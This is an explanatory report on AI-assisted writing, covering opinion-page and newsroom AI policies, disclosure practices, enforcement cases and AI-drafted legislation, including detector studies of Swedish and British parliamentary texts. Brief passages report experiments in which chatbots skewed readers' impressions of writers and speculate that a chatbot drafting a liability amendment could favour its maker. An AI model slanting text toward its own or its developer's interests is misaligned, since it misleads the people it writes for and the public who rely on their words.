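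*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation, based on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Judging the AI's suggestions became a central part of the work and took time away from thinking up ideas and putting them into words. The writers felt in full control because, in principle, they could always edit the text. Such a writer could sincerely tell Tofel that she stands behind every word without having noticed how many of the ideas came from the software.

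Human ghostwriters distort too, as Tony Schwartz said he had done for Donald Trump. None of these experiments compared AI with a human aide, so they don't establish which distorts more. But the three chatbots that Röttger and colleagues tested, each from a different company, nearly always changed readers' impressions in the same direction and made the writers seem more alike. A hundred executives with a hundred different aides are less likely to sound the same, which gives some support to Socolow's worry about fungible columns.

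### What other newspapers allow

Few editors have endorsed the Journal's position in public. After Gigot's column, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news industry, contacted opinion editors at 24 American newspapers, and none of those who replied was willing to follow the Journal. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises their answers and carries a disclosure that AI drafted it and editors revised it. Editors tempted to follow the Journal had little reason to tell Benton, so opinion may be less one-sided than the replies suggest.

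The table combines some of those answers with the rules at the largest papers, as reported by Reed Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, and Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*

| Newspaper | What outside contributors may use AI for |
|---|---|
| New York Times | No part of the writing. Since May 2026 this includes using it to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" |
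| Washington Post | Nothing. Writers must confirm that neither AI nor editing software created or manipulated the piece |
| Financial Times | No part of the writing process |
| USA Today | Basic spelling and grammar checks |
| Los Angeles Times | Research and reporting, but not generated text |
| Chicago Tribune | No stated allowance. The editor wants opinions "crafted and honed by humans" |
| Wall Street Journal | Drafting, if the argument is the contributor's own, with no disclosure |

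Earlier in August 2026 the Financial Times had added a note about AI to Ricardo Hausmann's column on tariffs. Hausmann was publicly corrected for using AI to shorten a draft, even though Druckenmiller, who had used it much more heavily, was publicly defended. The FT's note is a useful model because it described what the software had done and at what stage, but the paper added it only after readers had become suspicious.

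Strict rules are hard to apply. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, published an essay in the Washington Post in August. He told Albergotti that the thinking was his own and that he had then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. The Post's policy, as worded, seems to rule out even the grammar check. Schnell isn't a native English speaker, and a sympathetic copy editor would have given him the same help.

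Megan Schrader, the Denver Post's editorial page editor, screens submissions with an AI detector and is still certain that the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material. Gigot has a point when he writes that it wouldn't be honest to claim that the Journal's contributors never use AI, and a ban that editors can't enforce mostly catches people who admit using it. But he might have concluded that editors should ask about AI use before publication. Contributors will be more willing to admit it then, when the worst outcome is a rewrite, than if a reporter calls afterwards.

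Newspapers already print op-eds that communications staff have written or heavily edited for executives and officials, so Helen Jung of the Oregonian thought it would be hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their own writing with AI. None of the rules in the table settles this problem. Jung would still refuse a piece if AI had produced the draft or the argument. A senator whose aide wrote every word complies with the Times's ban on AI, but a retired teacher who asks ChatGPT to tidy up her own paragraphs breaks it. The aide may also have used ChatGPT, in which case the senator could unknowingly give the Washington Post a false assurance that no AI was involved.

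## Newsroom rules on AI since 2023

The New York Times's strict AI rules for outside contributors do not apply to its staff, who have their own guidelines and a list of approved tools, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The difference makes some sense, because an editor can train a colleague and ask how she works but may know a freelancer only through emails. Staff rules also have to cover more than the prose that contributors mostly hand in, since a reporter may use AI to search documents or transcribe interviews before she writes anything.

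### How the rules have changed

Newsrooms began writing AI rules within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 Reuters' editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, and its ethics editor, Alix Freedman, sent staff a memo of "preliminary thinking", which Roush (2023) reprinted. Reuters already published news produced by software, and The Baron's *AI at Reuters* (2023) quotes Galloni calling this "a longstanding and essential practice". She advised staff to be sceptical and verify.

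The Guardian published principles in June 2023 that required journalists who wanted to use generative AI in any way to argue that it would benefit readers, get an editor's approval and disclose the use to readers, Press Gazette reported. The Associated Press let staff experiment with ChatGPT but not create anything publishable with it, and required them to treat its output as "unvetted source material".

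The Wall Street Journal's newsroom also drafted its first policy that year. Tess Jeffers, its head of newsroom AI and data, recalls in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that her team wanted to lead with excitement rather than fear. The guidelines open with AI's "incredible opportunities", and the first prohibition comes five paragraphs down.

AP has since relaxed its rules a good deal. In 2024 it began labelling AI translations and letting an AI model suggest headlines for some stories, with an editor reviewing the suggestions, according to Associated Press' *Updates to generative AI standards*. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AP journalists could also use AI for early research, document summaries, transcription, grammar and story summaries. AP keeps changing the rules, and White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026)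 lists an AP announcement of updated standards in October.

Reuters now puts AI-written bullet points at the top of some stories, mainly for its financial clients. Galloni told Press Gazette that the agency had worried the bullet points would stop people reading the stories, but they hadn't. The Times adopted general principles on AI in March 2024 (reprinted in InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*) and approved specific tools for its newsroom in February 2025. The approved list included models from OpenAI and Microsoft, which the Times was suing for training AI on its articles (Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025)).

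Other newsrooms have stayed strict. Honolulu Civil Beat, a nonprofit newsroom in Hawaii, published *Civil Beat's Artificial Intelligence Policy* on 22 October 2026. The newsroom promises that its journalists will never use AI to write stories. They may use it for background tasks, such as transcribing recordings and collecting data from public websites.

The table compares six sets of staff rules. The details for the Times come from eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*, those for the Guardian from MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code*, and those for Bloomberg and Axios from the editors CJR interviewed.

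| Newsroom and date of rules | What staff may not do | Who has to approve or check | When readers get a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, July 2026 | Let AI replace original reporting, verification of sources, fact-checking or editorial judgement | A journalist reviews all AI output | When AI has translated a story (a 2024 rule) |
| New York Times, February 2025 | Use AI to draft or significantly revise an article | Staff use only approved tools | When the Times publishes AI-generated images or video |
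| The Guardian, 2023 | Put AI text or images directly into published journalism, except in exceptional cases | The senior duty editor approves each exception | For every exception, on the article itself |
| Bloomberg, July 2026 | Use AI to write or edit a story from scratch | A person oversees everything before publication | When AI played a significant part |
| Axios, July 2026 | Create text with generative AI, though it may suggest headlines | Reporters edit the suggestions | Axios has no AI-written articles to label, and promises to tell readers if that changes |
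| Honolulu Civil Beat, October 2026 | Use AI to write stories, or to create or alter photos | An editor reviews each new tool, and a reporter checks the results of any significant use | The policy has no provision for notes, since AI may not write |

Newsrooms agree much more closely about who answers for errors. AP has held every journalist accountable for the accuracy of their work in each version of its rules. Laura Zelenko, who oversees editorial standards at Bloomberg News, told CJR that its journalists are responsible for every word they publish. The *AI Policy* of FāVS News, a small religion news site in Washington State, also makes its journalists responsible for everything they produce.

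These rules require reporters to adopt an AI tool's words as their own, as a president does with a speechwriter's. That is fair to reporters who have time to check the words, but less fair to those at the Cleveland Plain Dealer, whose managers run an AI rewrite desk and expect four stories a day. If a reporter checks a draft carelessly, whoever set the quota shares the blame.

Many policies are vaguer than the table suggests. Research reviewed in CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026) found that newsroom policies tend to stress principles and values and often lack practical guidance. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, defends this emphasis, arguing that specific rules and recommended models soon go out of date. He told CJR that he doubted whether anyone at Zetland ever looked at its policy, and said the company relied on ingrained ethics instead. That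 may work among colleagues who talk every day, but readers can't inspect a newsroom's culture, and new reporters haven't absorbed it yet.

### When readers get a note

Newsrooms that allow some AI writing follow one of three rules about telling readers:

- **Any use.** Readers get a note whenever AI contributed. The Guardian's 2023 principles worked this way.
- **Significant use.** Readers get a note only when AI did a lot. Bloomberg labels "significant" use, and FāVS News explains AI's part if it was a "major" one.
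- **Human review.** Readers get no note if a journalist has checked the text. The Plain Dealer does this when it prints a reporter's name alone above a story that its AI rewrite desk drafted.

Suppose a reporter has 400 words of notes on a planning meeting. The council approved sixty new homes by five votes to three. One councillor abstained because he owns land beside the site. Two of the three residents who spoke opposed the plan. She asks an AI tool to condense the notes into two paragraphs for a six-paragraph story. The tool writes that "residents opposed the plan" and leaves out the abstention. She corrects the sentence about the residents, trims a clause and files the story without noticing the omission.

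Under the any-use rule, the story ends with a line such as "The reporter used AI to condense her notes and edited the result." This doesn't restore the missing councillor, but a reader who was at the meeting can reasonably guess that the AI left him out, and can ask the editor about it.

The significant-use rule gives no clear answer. AI produced a third of the paragraphs, which sounds significant, but the reporter gathered every fact, which suggests that it wasn't. The software wrote most of the sentences that remain in those two paragraphs, and it also dropped the abstention. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, has criticised the word "substantially" in a New York bill on labelling AI news as similarly unclear. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), she asks whether using AI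 to polish grammar would be acceptable but using it for research would not.

Under the human-review rule, the story carries no note because the reporter read the paragraphs and changed them, and it would carry none even if she had read them and changed nothing. The rule depends on careful review, and CNET had to correct dozens of AI-written articles that it said an editor had thoroughly checked. Reviewers are also better at spotting a false sentence than a missing one. To notice that the abstention was missing, the reporter would have had to go back to her notes, which is the work she was trying to avoid.

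Axios and Honolulu Civil Beat would not have let her publish the paragraphs, and the Times's ban on AI drafting would probably rule them out too. A newsroom with a ban gives readers a general promise instead of notes on individual stories. The promise is simpler to understand, but if a reporter quietly breaks the ban, readers are worse off than they would be with no promise.

### Editing tools that nobody mentions

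Most newsrooms that label AI writing leave minor AI editing unlabelled, and there is a good case for doing so. Copy editors have always improved reporters' sentences without credit, and nobody expects a note about spell-check. If every story carried an AI label because software had corrected its punctuation, readers would stop noticing the labels on stories that software had drafted. RTDNA, an American association for broadcast journalists, generally prefers disclosure in its guidance *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Journalism*, but asks each newsroom to decide whether grammar and spelling tools count as AI.

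Short labels can also do harm. Cynthia Tu, a data reporter at Sahan Journal in Minnesota, told CJR that the paper's readers react more negatively when it mentions AI without explaining how and why it was used. When the paper does explain, she said, readers have thanked it for making the news more accessible. Martin Schori, a former director of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, thinks most people don't care which tools a newsroom uses and only want to know whether a person makes the bigger decisions and who is responsible. As evidence, he cites Aftonbladet's chatbot, which has answered seven or eight million questions without prompting a single email about its use of AI. But chatbot users know they are using AI, so the lack of emails is weak evidence of how readers feel about undisclosed AI in articles.

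Readers can't see where editing stops. Axios doesn't allow AI to create text, but its reporters can run their copy through a tool called Axiomizer, which suggests ways to sharpen sentences. A reporter who accepts a suggestion publishes a sentence that software worded. Axios would probably call that editing, which is reasonable. FāVS News allows AI to tighten language, which could mean deleting "very" or deleting "probably" from a councillor's claim that a budget cut will close two libraries.

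Readers face the same problem when they compare newsrooms, because a missing AI note means different things at each one and few people will look up the policies. At Honolulu Civil Beat, it means that no AI wrote the story. At Bloomberg, it means that AI played no significant part, and at the Plain Dealer, it means that a reporter checked the story.

Newsrooms could solve much of this by publishing a list of the uses they don't label, with an example of each. More than 60 per cent of respondents to a 2025 survey by Trusting News, a project on public trust in journalism, said news organisations should use AI only if they set clear ethical guidelines, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. A rule based on whole sentences would also be easier to apply than one based on significance. Readers would get a note if software wrote or removed whole sentences, but not if it only corrected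 spelling and grammar. The reporter at the planning meeting could follow that rule without asking her editor. The rule would not cover the deleted "probably", which only a careful writer can catch.

### What happens when someone breaks the rules

Judging by the cases Tobitt collects for Press Gazette, newsrooms punish AI mistakes very unevenly. In 2026 the New York Times corrected the article with the false Poilievre quotation, Crikey removed Jo Tarnawsky's four articles, and the Times stopped working with the freelance critic Alex Preston.

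The Times misreported what an opposition leader had said, but kept its article online with a correction. Crikey removed Tarnawsky's articles because it objected to how she had worked, not to anything false in them, and it told readers why. Press Gazette's collection also includes a Guardian page whose notice says only that the article was taken down "for editorial reasons", so readers couldn't tell whether its facts were wrong.

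The Wisconsin State Journal dismissed a reporter after AI invented a business, its owner and a quotation in one of her stories about a local development. Matthew DeFour, who runs the state bureau at the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his outlet would have caught such an error. His reporters were worried enough to ask what their AI policy was, and Wisconsin Watch was still writing one in July 2026.

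The Poilievre case exposes a gap in many of the rules in the table. They are strictest about drafting, but the Times's reporter went wrong during research, and the paper's staff guidance recommends AI for summarising research papers and analysing internal documents. A ban on AI drafting wouldn't have prevented the error, and a note about AI-written text wouldn't have warned readers about it. AP's 2023 rule on "unvetted source material" would have helped, because a reporter following it would look for a recording of the quotation.

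Days after the correction, the Times emailed freelancers a reminder of its AI rules. Harrison Dupré reported that the paper required their work to be "the product of human creativity and craft". Preston's case gave the paper a reason to write to freelancers, but a staff member had made the more recent mistake.

On 7 December 2026 the Washington Sun said that "a number of recent stories" had broken its policy, which allows AI for research and reporting but prohibits it in writing or editing. Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026) reports that the outlet took some of the stories down and edited others to remove "any suspected AI-generated content". In at least one case, an editor's note replaced the whole article.

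Replacing an article with a note is blunt, but it shows readers that something went wrong. Editing out the suspect sentences is kinder to the writer, but someone who read the earlier version may never find out which parts the Sun no longer trusts. The word "suspected" also suggests that the Sun couldn't tell from its own drafts which passages software had written. It might have been able to if it had kept the writers' notes and chat logs.

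Disciplining staff does not help where management wants the AI copy. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that Cris Tolomia wrote nearly all the daily reporting on the business site Quartz. Tolomia's byline appeared on at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. At that rate, an eight-hour day allows about nine minutes per article. Tolomia could have met a human-review rule by reading every article before publication, but nine minutes is not long enough to report a story or check one properly. Quartz also gave Tolomia no biography, photograph or email address, so readers who found an error had no obvious person to tell.

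### Codes, house policies and union contracts

American journalists have had a common ethics code for a century. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising it for the first time in twelve years, largely because of AI, and a committee produced a 967-word draft after a weekend meeting in Indianapolis in June 2026. Noveck (2026) points out in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the code is voluntary and nobody can enforce it.

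Newsroom staff usually can't hold their employer to its house policy, though the employer can enforce it against them. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the main union for American newspaper journalists, complains that newsrooms don't have to follow their own AI guidelines. "They can change them at will," he told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. AP has changed its rules several times since 2023, and its customers and reporters had to accept each version.

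A union contract is harder to change because neither management nor the union can rewrite it alone while it lasts. Disputes can go to an arbitrator, a neutral person whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative credits union negotiations over the past two years with producing the strongest AI guardrails in newsrooms.

Politico's union contract required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect journalists' work, and to apply its editorial standards and human oversight to AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. It later offered paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports from its journalism. The union objected to both, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, rejecting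 the company's argument that the live summaries didn't count as newsgathering.

The Politico ruling extended accountability to a decision by management. Dismissing a reporter for an AI error, as the Wisconsin State Journal did, does not hold accountable the people who bought the tool or set the deadline. Through a grievance, staff can challenge the company's decision to introduce the tool, or at least its decision to do so without consulting them first.

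Publishers fairly object that AI changes faster than contracts do. Jane Barrett, head of product at Reuters, says publishers need to keep reviewing their policies. Reuters has an AI committee, chaired by the editor-in-chief, that meets monthly to test tools against the agency's standards and can shut one down. A contract negotiated every few years can't adapt that quickly, but it can require notice, consultation and human review whatever model is in use. Wisconsin Watch has tried to combine the two approaches by giving the union and management equal representation on the committee writing its AI policy.

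Union contracts also usually don't cover freelancers such as Preston, and small newsrooms may have no union. Readers can't file grievances either. If a union and a publisher agree that AI may draft stories without disclosure, both can follow the contract without readers knowing that AI was used.

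## AI-drafted speeches and motions in legislatures

A newspaper can refuse a column or take it down because of how the writer produced it. A legislature has no editor, so a member's speech or bill goes before the chamber regardless of what help the member had in writing it.

### Two drafts that came to light

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, wanted to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. From his 49-word prompt, ChatGPT wrote a complete draft ordinance and a written justification. Rosário submitted the draft unchanged and did not tell his colleagues where it came from. All 36 councillors voted for it. It took effect on 23 November, and within days he disclosed ChatGPT's role. He told the Associated Press that the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed this earlier, and that this would have been unfair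 to residents. The council's president called the case a dangerous precedent, then conceded that such drafting would probably become common.

The councillors could read every clause and adopted the text by voting for it, and a rule about water meters has the same effect whoever drafted it. But Rosário kept quiet about the AI's role because he expected that knowing it would change his colleagues' decision, which is a good reason to think they were entitled to know. They might have rejected the draft out of prejudice, as he feared, or just read it more carefully.

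Anna Paulina Luna's office accidentally revealed that it had used Claude in summarising an amendment she proposed to the annual US defence bill. Claude's label appeared in the summary's first line, after a garbled phrase and a time stamp, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House of Representatives will debate, posts a short summary of each one proposed to the bill. For example, its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a proposal to require the commanding general of the District of Columbia National Guard to live in the District. Because there are hundreds of amendments, many members probably read little beyond these summaries.

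Novak (2026), in the Gizmodo article *MAGA Congresswoman Denies Using AI to Write Bill*, collected several explanations that Luna gave on 24 June 2026. Her first post said that her staff had "used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit". She deleted it and posted a new version, which said they had only checked the spelling and grammar of the summary. She also wrote that nobody drafts legislation with AI, because all House bill text comes from the chamber's own lawyers, who are not allowed to use AI.

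A Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. Congressional staff and outside groups increasingly write bills with chatbots, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026). OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers*, a summary itself labeled "AI generated," reports that congressional lawyers spend longer correcting these drafts than they would need to write their own. The lawyers therefore revise some chatbot-written text even if they never use a chatbot themselves.

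### Counting AI text in Sweden and Britain

Most AI drafts don't mention the chatbot. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) searched for text by large language models (LLMs) in 13,565 Swedish motions and 4,209 British written statements, published between 2021 and April 2026. A Swedish motion is a written proposal from one or more members of parliament. The British statements almost always come from ministers announcing policy, and civil servants usually draft them.

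The researchers built one detector for each language. They took 1,400 texts per country from 2014 to 2020, before the public had chatbots. Google's Gemini summarised each text, and an AI model then wrote a new one from the summary. The researchers chose this method because a politician would probably also start with a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the English ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the other half.

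Training gives a weight to each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, that appears often enough. A word that occurs 30 times in the AI paragraphs and 10 times in the human ones starts at (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.5. Words that are more common in the human paragraphs start below zero. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. The detector scores a new text by adding up the weights of its words and word pairs, plus a constant, and classifies it as AI if the total is zero or more.

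On paragraphs kept out of training, the English detector was right 95 per cent of the time and the Swedish one 97 per cent. As a harder test, the researchers ran both on real texts from 2021 (for Sweden, the 2021–22 session), before ChatGPT existed, so any text they flagged had to be a mistake. Applied to whole texts, the detectors wrongly flagged only one in each country. The researchers then checked each text paragraph by paragraph, skipping very short paragraphs and uncertain scores, and flagged the text if even one paragraph looked like AI. This method catches partial AI use but makes more mistakes.

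| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| UK, 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| UK, 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Sweden, 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Sweden, 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

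News reports mostly used the figures in the right-hand column, about 15 per cent of British statements and nearly 10 per cent of Swedish motions. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) puts the Swedish figure at around 300 motions in the last session. The researchers searched the texts for the names of chatbots and terms such as "language model", read every match themselves, and found no disclosure of AI use in either country.

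The right-hand column needs correcting for false positives, human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI. If 2.4 per cent of human-written British statements still trigger the detector, the true British share in 2026 is nearer 13 per cent. The same correction puts Sweden at about 8.5 per cent. Britain's 2022 figure of 3.5 per cent is nearly all error, since ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reported that AI use had quadrupled in four years, but it used that 3.5 per cent as the starting point, when the real figure was close to zero.

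Sweden's figures are more convincing than Britain's. They rise steadily on both measures, and 6.5 per cent of the last session's motions is roughly 200 texts. Britain's 2.1 per cent for early 2026 is about seven of some 330 statements. The increase may well be real, but a few officials in one department could have caused much of it.

According to the universities' press releases, the researchers also found no significant differences between political parties. The preprint gives no figures by party, so the claim is hard to assess. It doesn't mean much for Britain, where nearly all ministers were Conservative until July 2024 and have been Labour since, so comparing the parties largely means comparing two periods. It is more interesting for Sweden, where members of every party submit motions at the same time.

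The detectors can't identify which tool someone used, or separate AI drafting from heavy AI editing. Suvanto and colleagues trained them only on texts that AI had composed from a summary, and they acknowledge that many real texts probably mix human and AI writing. They also left out Swedish motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which made up more than half of those submitted. The detectors probably also missed some AI text. When the researchers asked Gemini to make one AI paragraph sound more human, the new version narrowly passed as human writing, though it was much shorter.

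### "I rise to speak"

Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, made the same accusation with much simpler evidence. During a House of Commons debate on the Chagos Islands in September 2025, he complained that Labour members were reading out "ChatGPT generated press releases". He said he could tell from the phrase "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism (The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*).

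The online magazine Pimlico Journal counted words and phrases in Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025. TechRound's *ChatGPT Takes Over The Commons* reports that "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" became much more common after ChatGPT's launch. DESIblitz adds "bustling" to the list. Starting the count in 2007 was sensible because it shows how often MPs used these words before they had chatbots.

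A phrase can become more common in Parliament for reasons other than ChatGPT. "I rise to speak" is nearly 200 years old in the Commons, according to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* counted 601 uses in both Houses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, against 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. If ChatGPT were the only cause, the 2024 count should have been higher than the 2023 count. But the 2024 general election closed Parliament for several weeks, and it brought in more than 300 new MPs, who may have copied each other's formal openings. MPs were also making more and shorter speeches, as *Why are MPs speaking more often but for less time?* (Bhattacharya and Holden Bates, 2024) had already noted, and every extra speech needs an opening. ChatGPT probably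 explains part of the jump in 2025, but the count can't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

Suvanto and colleagues show that single words prove little about whether a text is AI-written. One AI paragraph in their test scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which is more common in human writing, cut the score to 8.8. Seven such substitutions cut it to 2.9, which still counts as AI. The word "constructive" pushes a text's score towards AI, but it also appears in a human-written statement on whaling that the detector correctly classified as human. An MP who has heard Tugendhat's joke can delete "I rise to speak", but this will barely change how the detector scores the rest of the paragraph.

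Sergio Bárcena, who teaches at Tec de Monterrey and founded a group that monitors legislators, first surveyed advisers at the Mexico City Congress. AI use was already common, especially among younger advisers and for summaries, though it had added to their work. In TecScience's *ChatGPT in Mexican Congress*, he said he didn't expect legislators to admit using AI because the media "lynches" those who do. His team therefore searched speeches for "linguistic traces" of AI, such as the words "vision" and "strengthen", lists that run "first, second, third", and sentences built on "not only… but".

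These traces were much more frequent in speeches from September 2024 onwards than in speeches from 2021. But politicians numbered their points long before ChatGPT. A new federal Congress also took its seats that month, so some of the change may come from new speakers. Bárcena's survey is better evidence that legislative staff use AI, because the advisers told him they do.

### What the rules cover

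The US House has the most detailed rules of the legislatures compared below. In 2024 its administration committee held a private meeting with House officials, outside experts and about 150 chiefs of staff, which led to the first guidance. The House later bought 6,000 Copilot licences, about half of which are now in use. Under its internal policy, which The Washington Post obtained along with the Senate's, House staff may not give a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' details, make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), let AI decide personnel matters or use it to finalise legislation. In theory, someone who breaks the rules could lose their job or go to prison, but nobody the newspaper asked knew of any case of formal discipline. Most staff it interviewed didn't know the rules.

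Senate offices may use ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that they may not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety. Both chambers encourage offices to write their own policies. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, requires her staff to take AI training and bans AI from producing "final products" such as floor speeches. Her office runs unannounced checks.

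| Legislature | Data security | Accuracy | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | Staff may not enter sensitive material | A person must finish any legislation | No requirement |
| US Senate | Offices may use only approved tools | Each office decides | No requirement |
| UK Parliament | General data protection law covers constituents' details | Left largely to members and their staff | Advice only |
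| Mexican Congress | No clear AI guidelines | No clear AI guidelines | No clear AI guidelines |

The House rules mainly keep information from leaking out of congressional offices. Luna's staffer broke none of them by pasting Claude's answer into a public document, apparently without reading it, though he would have if he had pasted a constituent's medical records into Claude.

The UK government's AI Playbook advises officials to be open about where they use AI, but Holyrood notes that it doesn't cover MPs. The playbook is still relevant to the British texts in the Chalmers and Napier study, because officials draft most written statements. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version. Suvanto and colleagues call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of such guidelines.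 This seems harsh, since they acknowledge that none of the guidelines is binding. In the UK, 31 MPs have signed a motion, UK Parliament's *AI content labelling* (2026), that describes mandatory labels on AI content online as "straightforward, proportionate, and technically feasible".

Sweden had no binding disclosure rule during the years the study covered. New EU transparency rules took effect in August 2026, but Suvanto, the study's lead author, calls them rather vague and notes that they exempt AI used only for editing.

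### Who should write a member's words

Members who defend AI drafting usually say that staff always wrote these texts and that a person still approves them. Mike Reader, a Labour MP who gets more than 500 emails a week, uses AI to draft replies. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*, he writes that his office has "trained" its tool on his policies and red lines, and that someone always checks and personalises the result. (His team also plays "ChatGPT Bingo", spotting chatbot phrases in other members' speeches.)

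Amber Hulse, a Republican in the South Dakota state Senate, uses AI for research, constituents' emails, speeches and bills. State senators there have no full-time staff, so a rule against AI drafting would burden her far more than it would a US senator with a press office. Charlotte Nichols, a Labour MP, avoids AI but could see a use for it in press releases, because she employs nobody to write them. She doubted that it would save time on letters, since her staff would have to check everything it produced.

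Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, thinks that answering constituents with ChatGPT "makes a mockery" of an MP's role, and that members need to write speeches from scratch to develop their own style. Tugendhat went further and called the chamber "a complete waste of time". His complaint was partly about loyal backbenchers praising the government, which they also did before ChatGPT. A speech that an aide finished the night before can't answer the previous speaker either. But AI makes such speeches easier to produce, so an MP who might once have stayed silent can now generate five minutes of praise in seconds and use the chamber's time to deliver it.

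AI may already be increasing the number of written questions to ministers. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reported that MPs and peers asked twice as many in 2025 as in 2024, and that Commons clerks blamed AI. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, has asked whether ambitious new MPs might be responsible instead. The 2024 figure was also unusually low because of that year's election. If the clerks are right, civil servants are spending time on answers that the members who asked barely wanted. The Spectator also reported that Parliament had begun using an AI tool against members who rely on AI too much.

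The Washington Post notes that a member can summon or fire a speechwriter, whereas a chatbot belongs to a company that Congress is supposed to regulate. If a staffer asked a chatbot to draft an amendment on AI companies' liability, it could favour its maker. Nothing in these accounts suggests that this has happened, but the opinion experiments with biased assistants suggest that the staffer probably wouldn't notice if it did. Chatbots can also restrict what a member says more openly. The House's version of Copilot won't criticise politicians or parties, which would rule out a good share of most floor speeches.

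In December 2022, Luke Evans, a Conservative MP, read the Commons a Churchillian speech about the past year and, when a Labour member asked whether he had written it himself, said that ChatGPT had (LBC). Evans was making a point about the technology, so the admission did him no harm. A member who uses AI for an ordinary speech on bus services has less reason to mention it. In Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), Jan Riise, the Swedish Green Party's spokesperson on AI, says politicians should label their AI use, though he prefers to rely on his own words.

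### Privilege, the record and elections

Legislators answer for their words whether or not they disclose who wrote them, but rarely in court. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 stops courts from questioning what members say in Parliament, a protection known as parliamentary privilege. The US Constitution has a similar clause for Congress. If an MP read out a chatbot's false claim that a named care home owner had a conviction for fraud, the owner could not sue over the speech. The same would be true if the MP or an aide had written the claim. The owner could sue if a newspaper printed it in the MP's column.

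In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that this protection covers an aide's work if it would cover the member doing the same thing, so it would probably protect a staffer who typed the prompt for a floor speech. But in 1979 the Court held that it doesn't cover a senator's press releases and newsletters. An office that reuses an AI-drafted speech as a press release could therefore face a libel case over a sentence that was protected in the chamber.

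In the chamber, other members can challenge a false statement and demand a correction. Under Britain's ministerial code, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. The word "knowingly" helps a minister who unknowingly reads out a figure invented by AI, much as it would if a civil servant had made the mistake. The minister would still have to correct the record and explain why nobody had checked the figure.

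The official record attaches a name to every speech, motion and vote. This made the Chalmers and Napier study possible, and it is why Luna, rather than her unnamed staffer, had to explain the defence bill summary. But the record doesn't include prompts or drafts, so it shows who is responsible for a mistake much better than it shows how the mistake happened.

Voters can use the record to judge a member's positions without knowing who drafted her speeches. All 36 councillors in Porto Alegre voted for the water meter ordinance, so anyone who disliked it could blame them all. Judging how much of the work a member does herself is harder. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) came out on 3 September, ten days before Sweden's general election. A Swedish voter could learn that about one motion in eleven seemed to contain AI text, but neither university named the members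 responsible, so she would have had to ask her own representative whether he was one of them.

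## Disclosure laws in the European Union and New York

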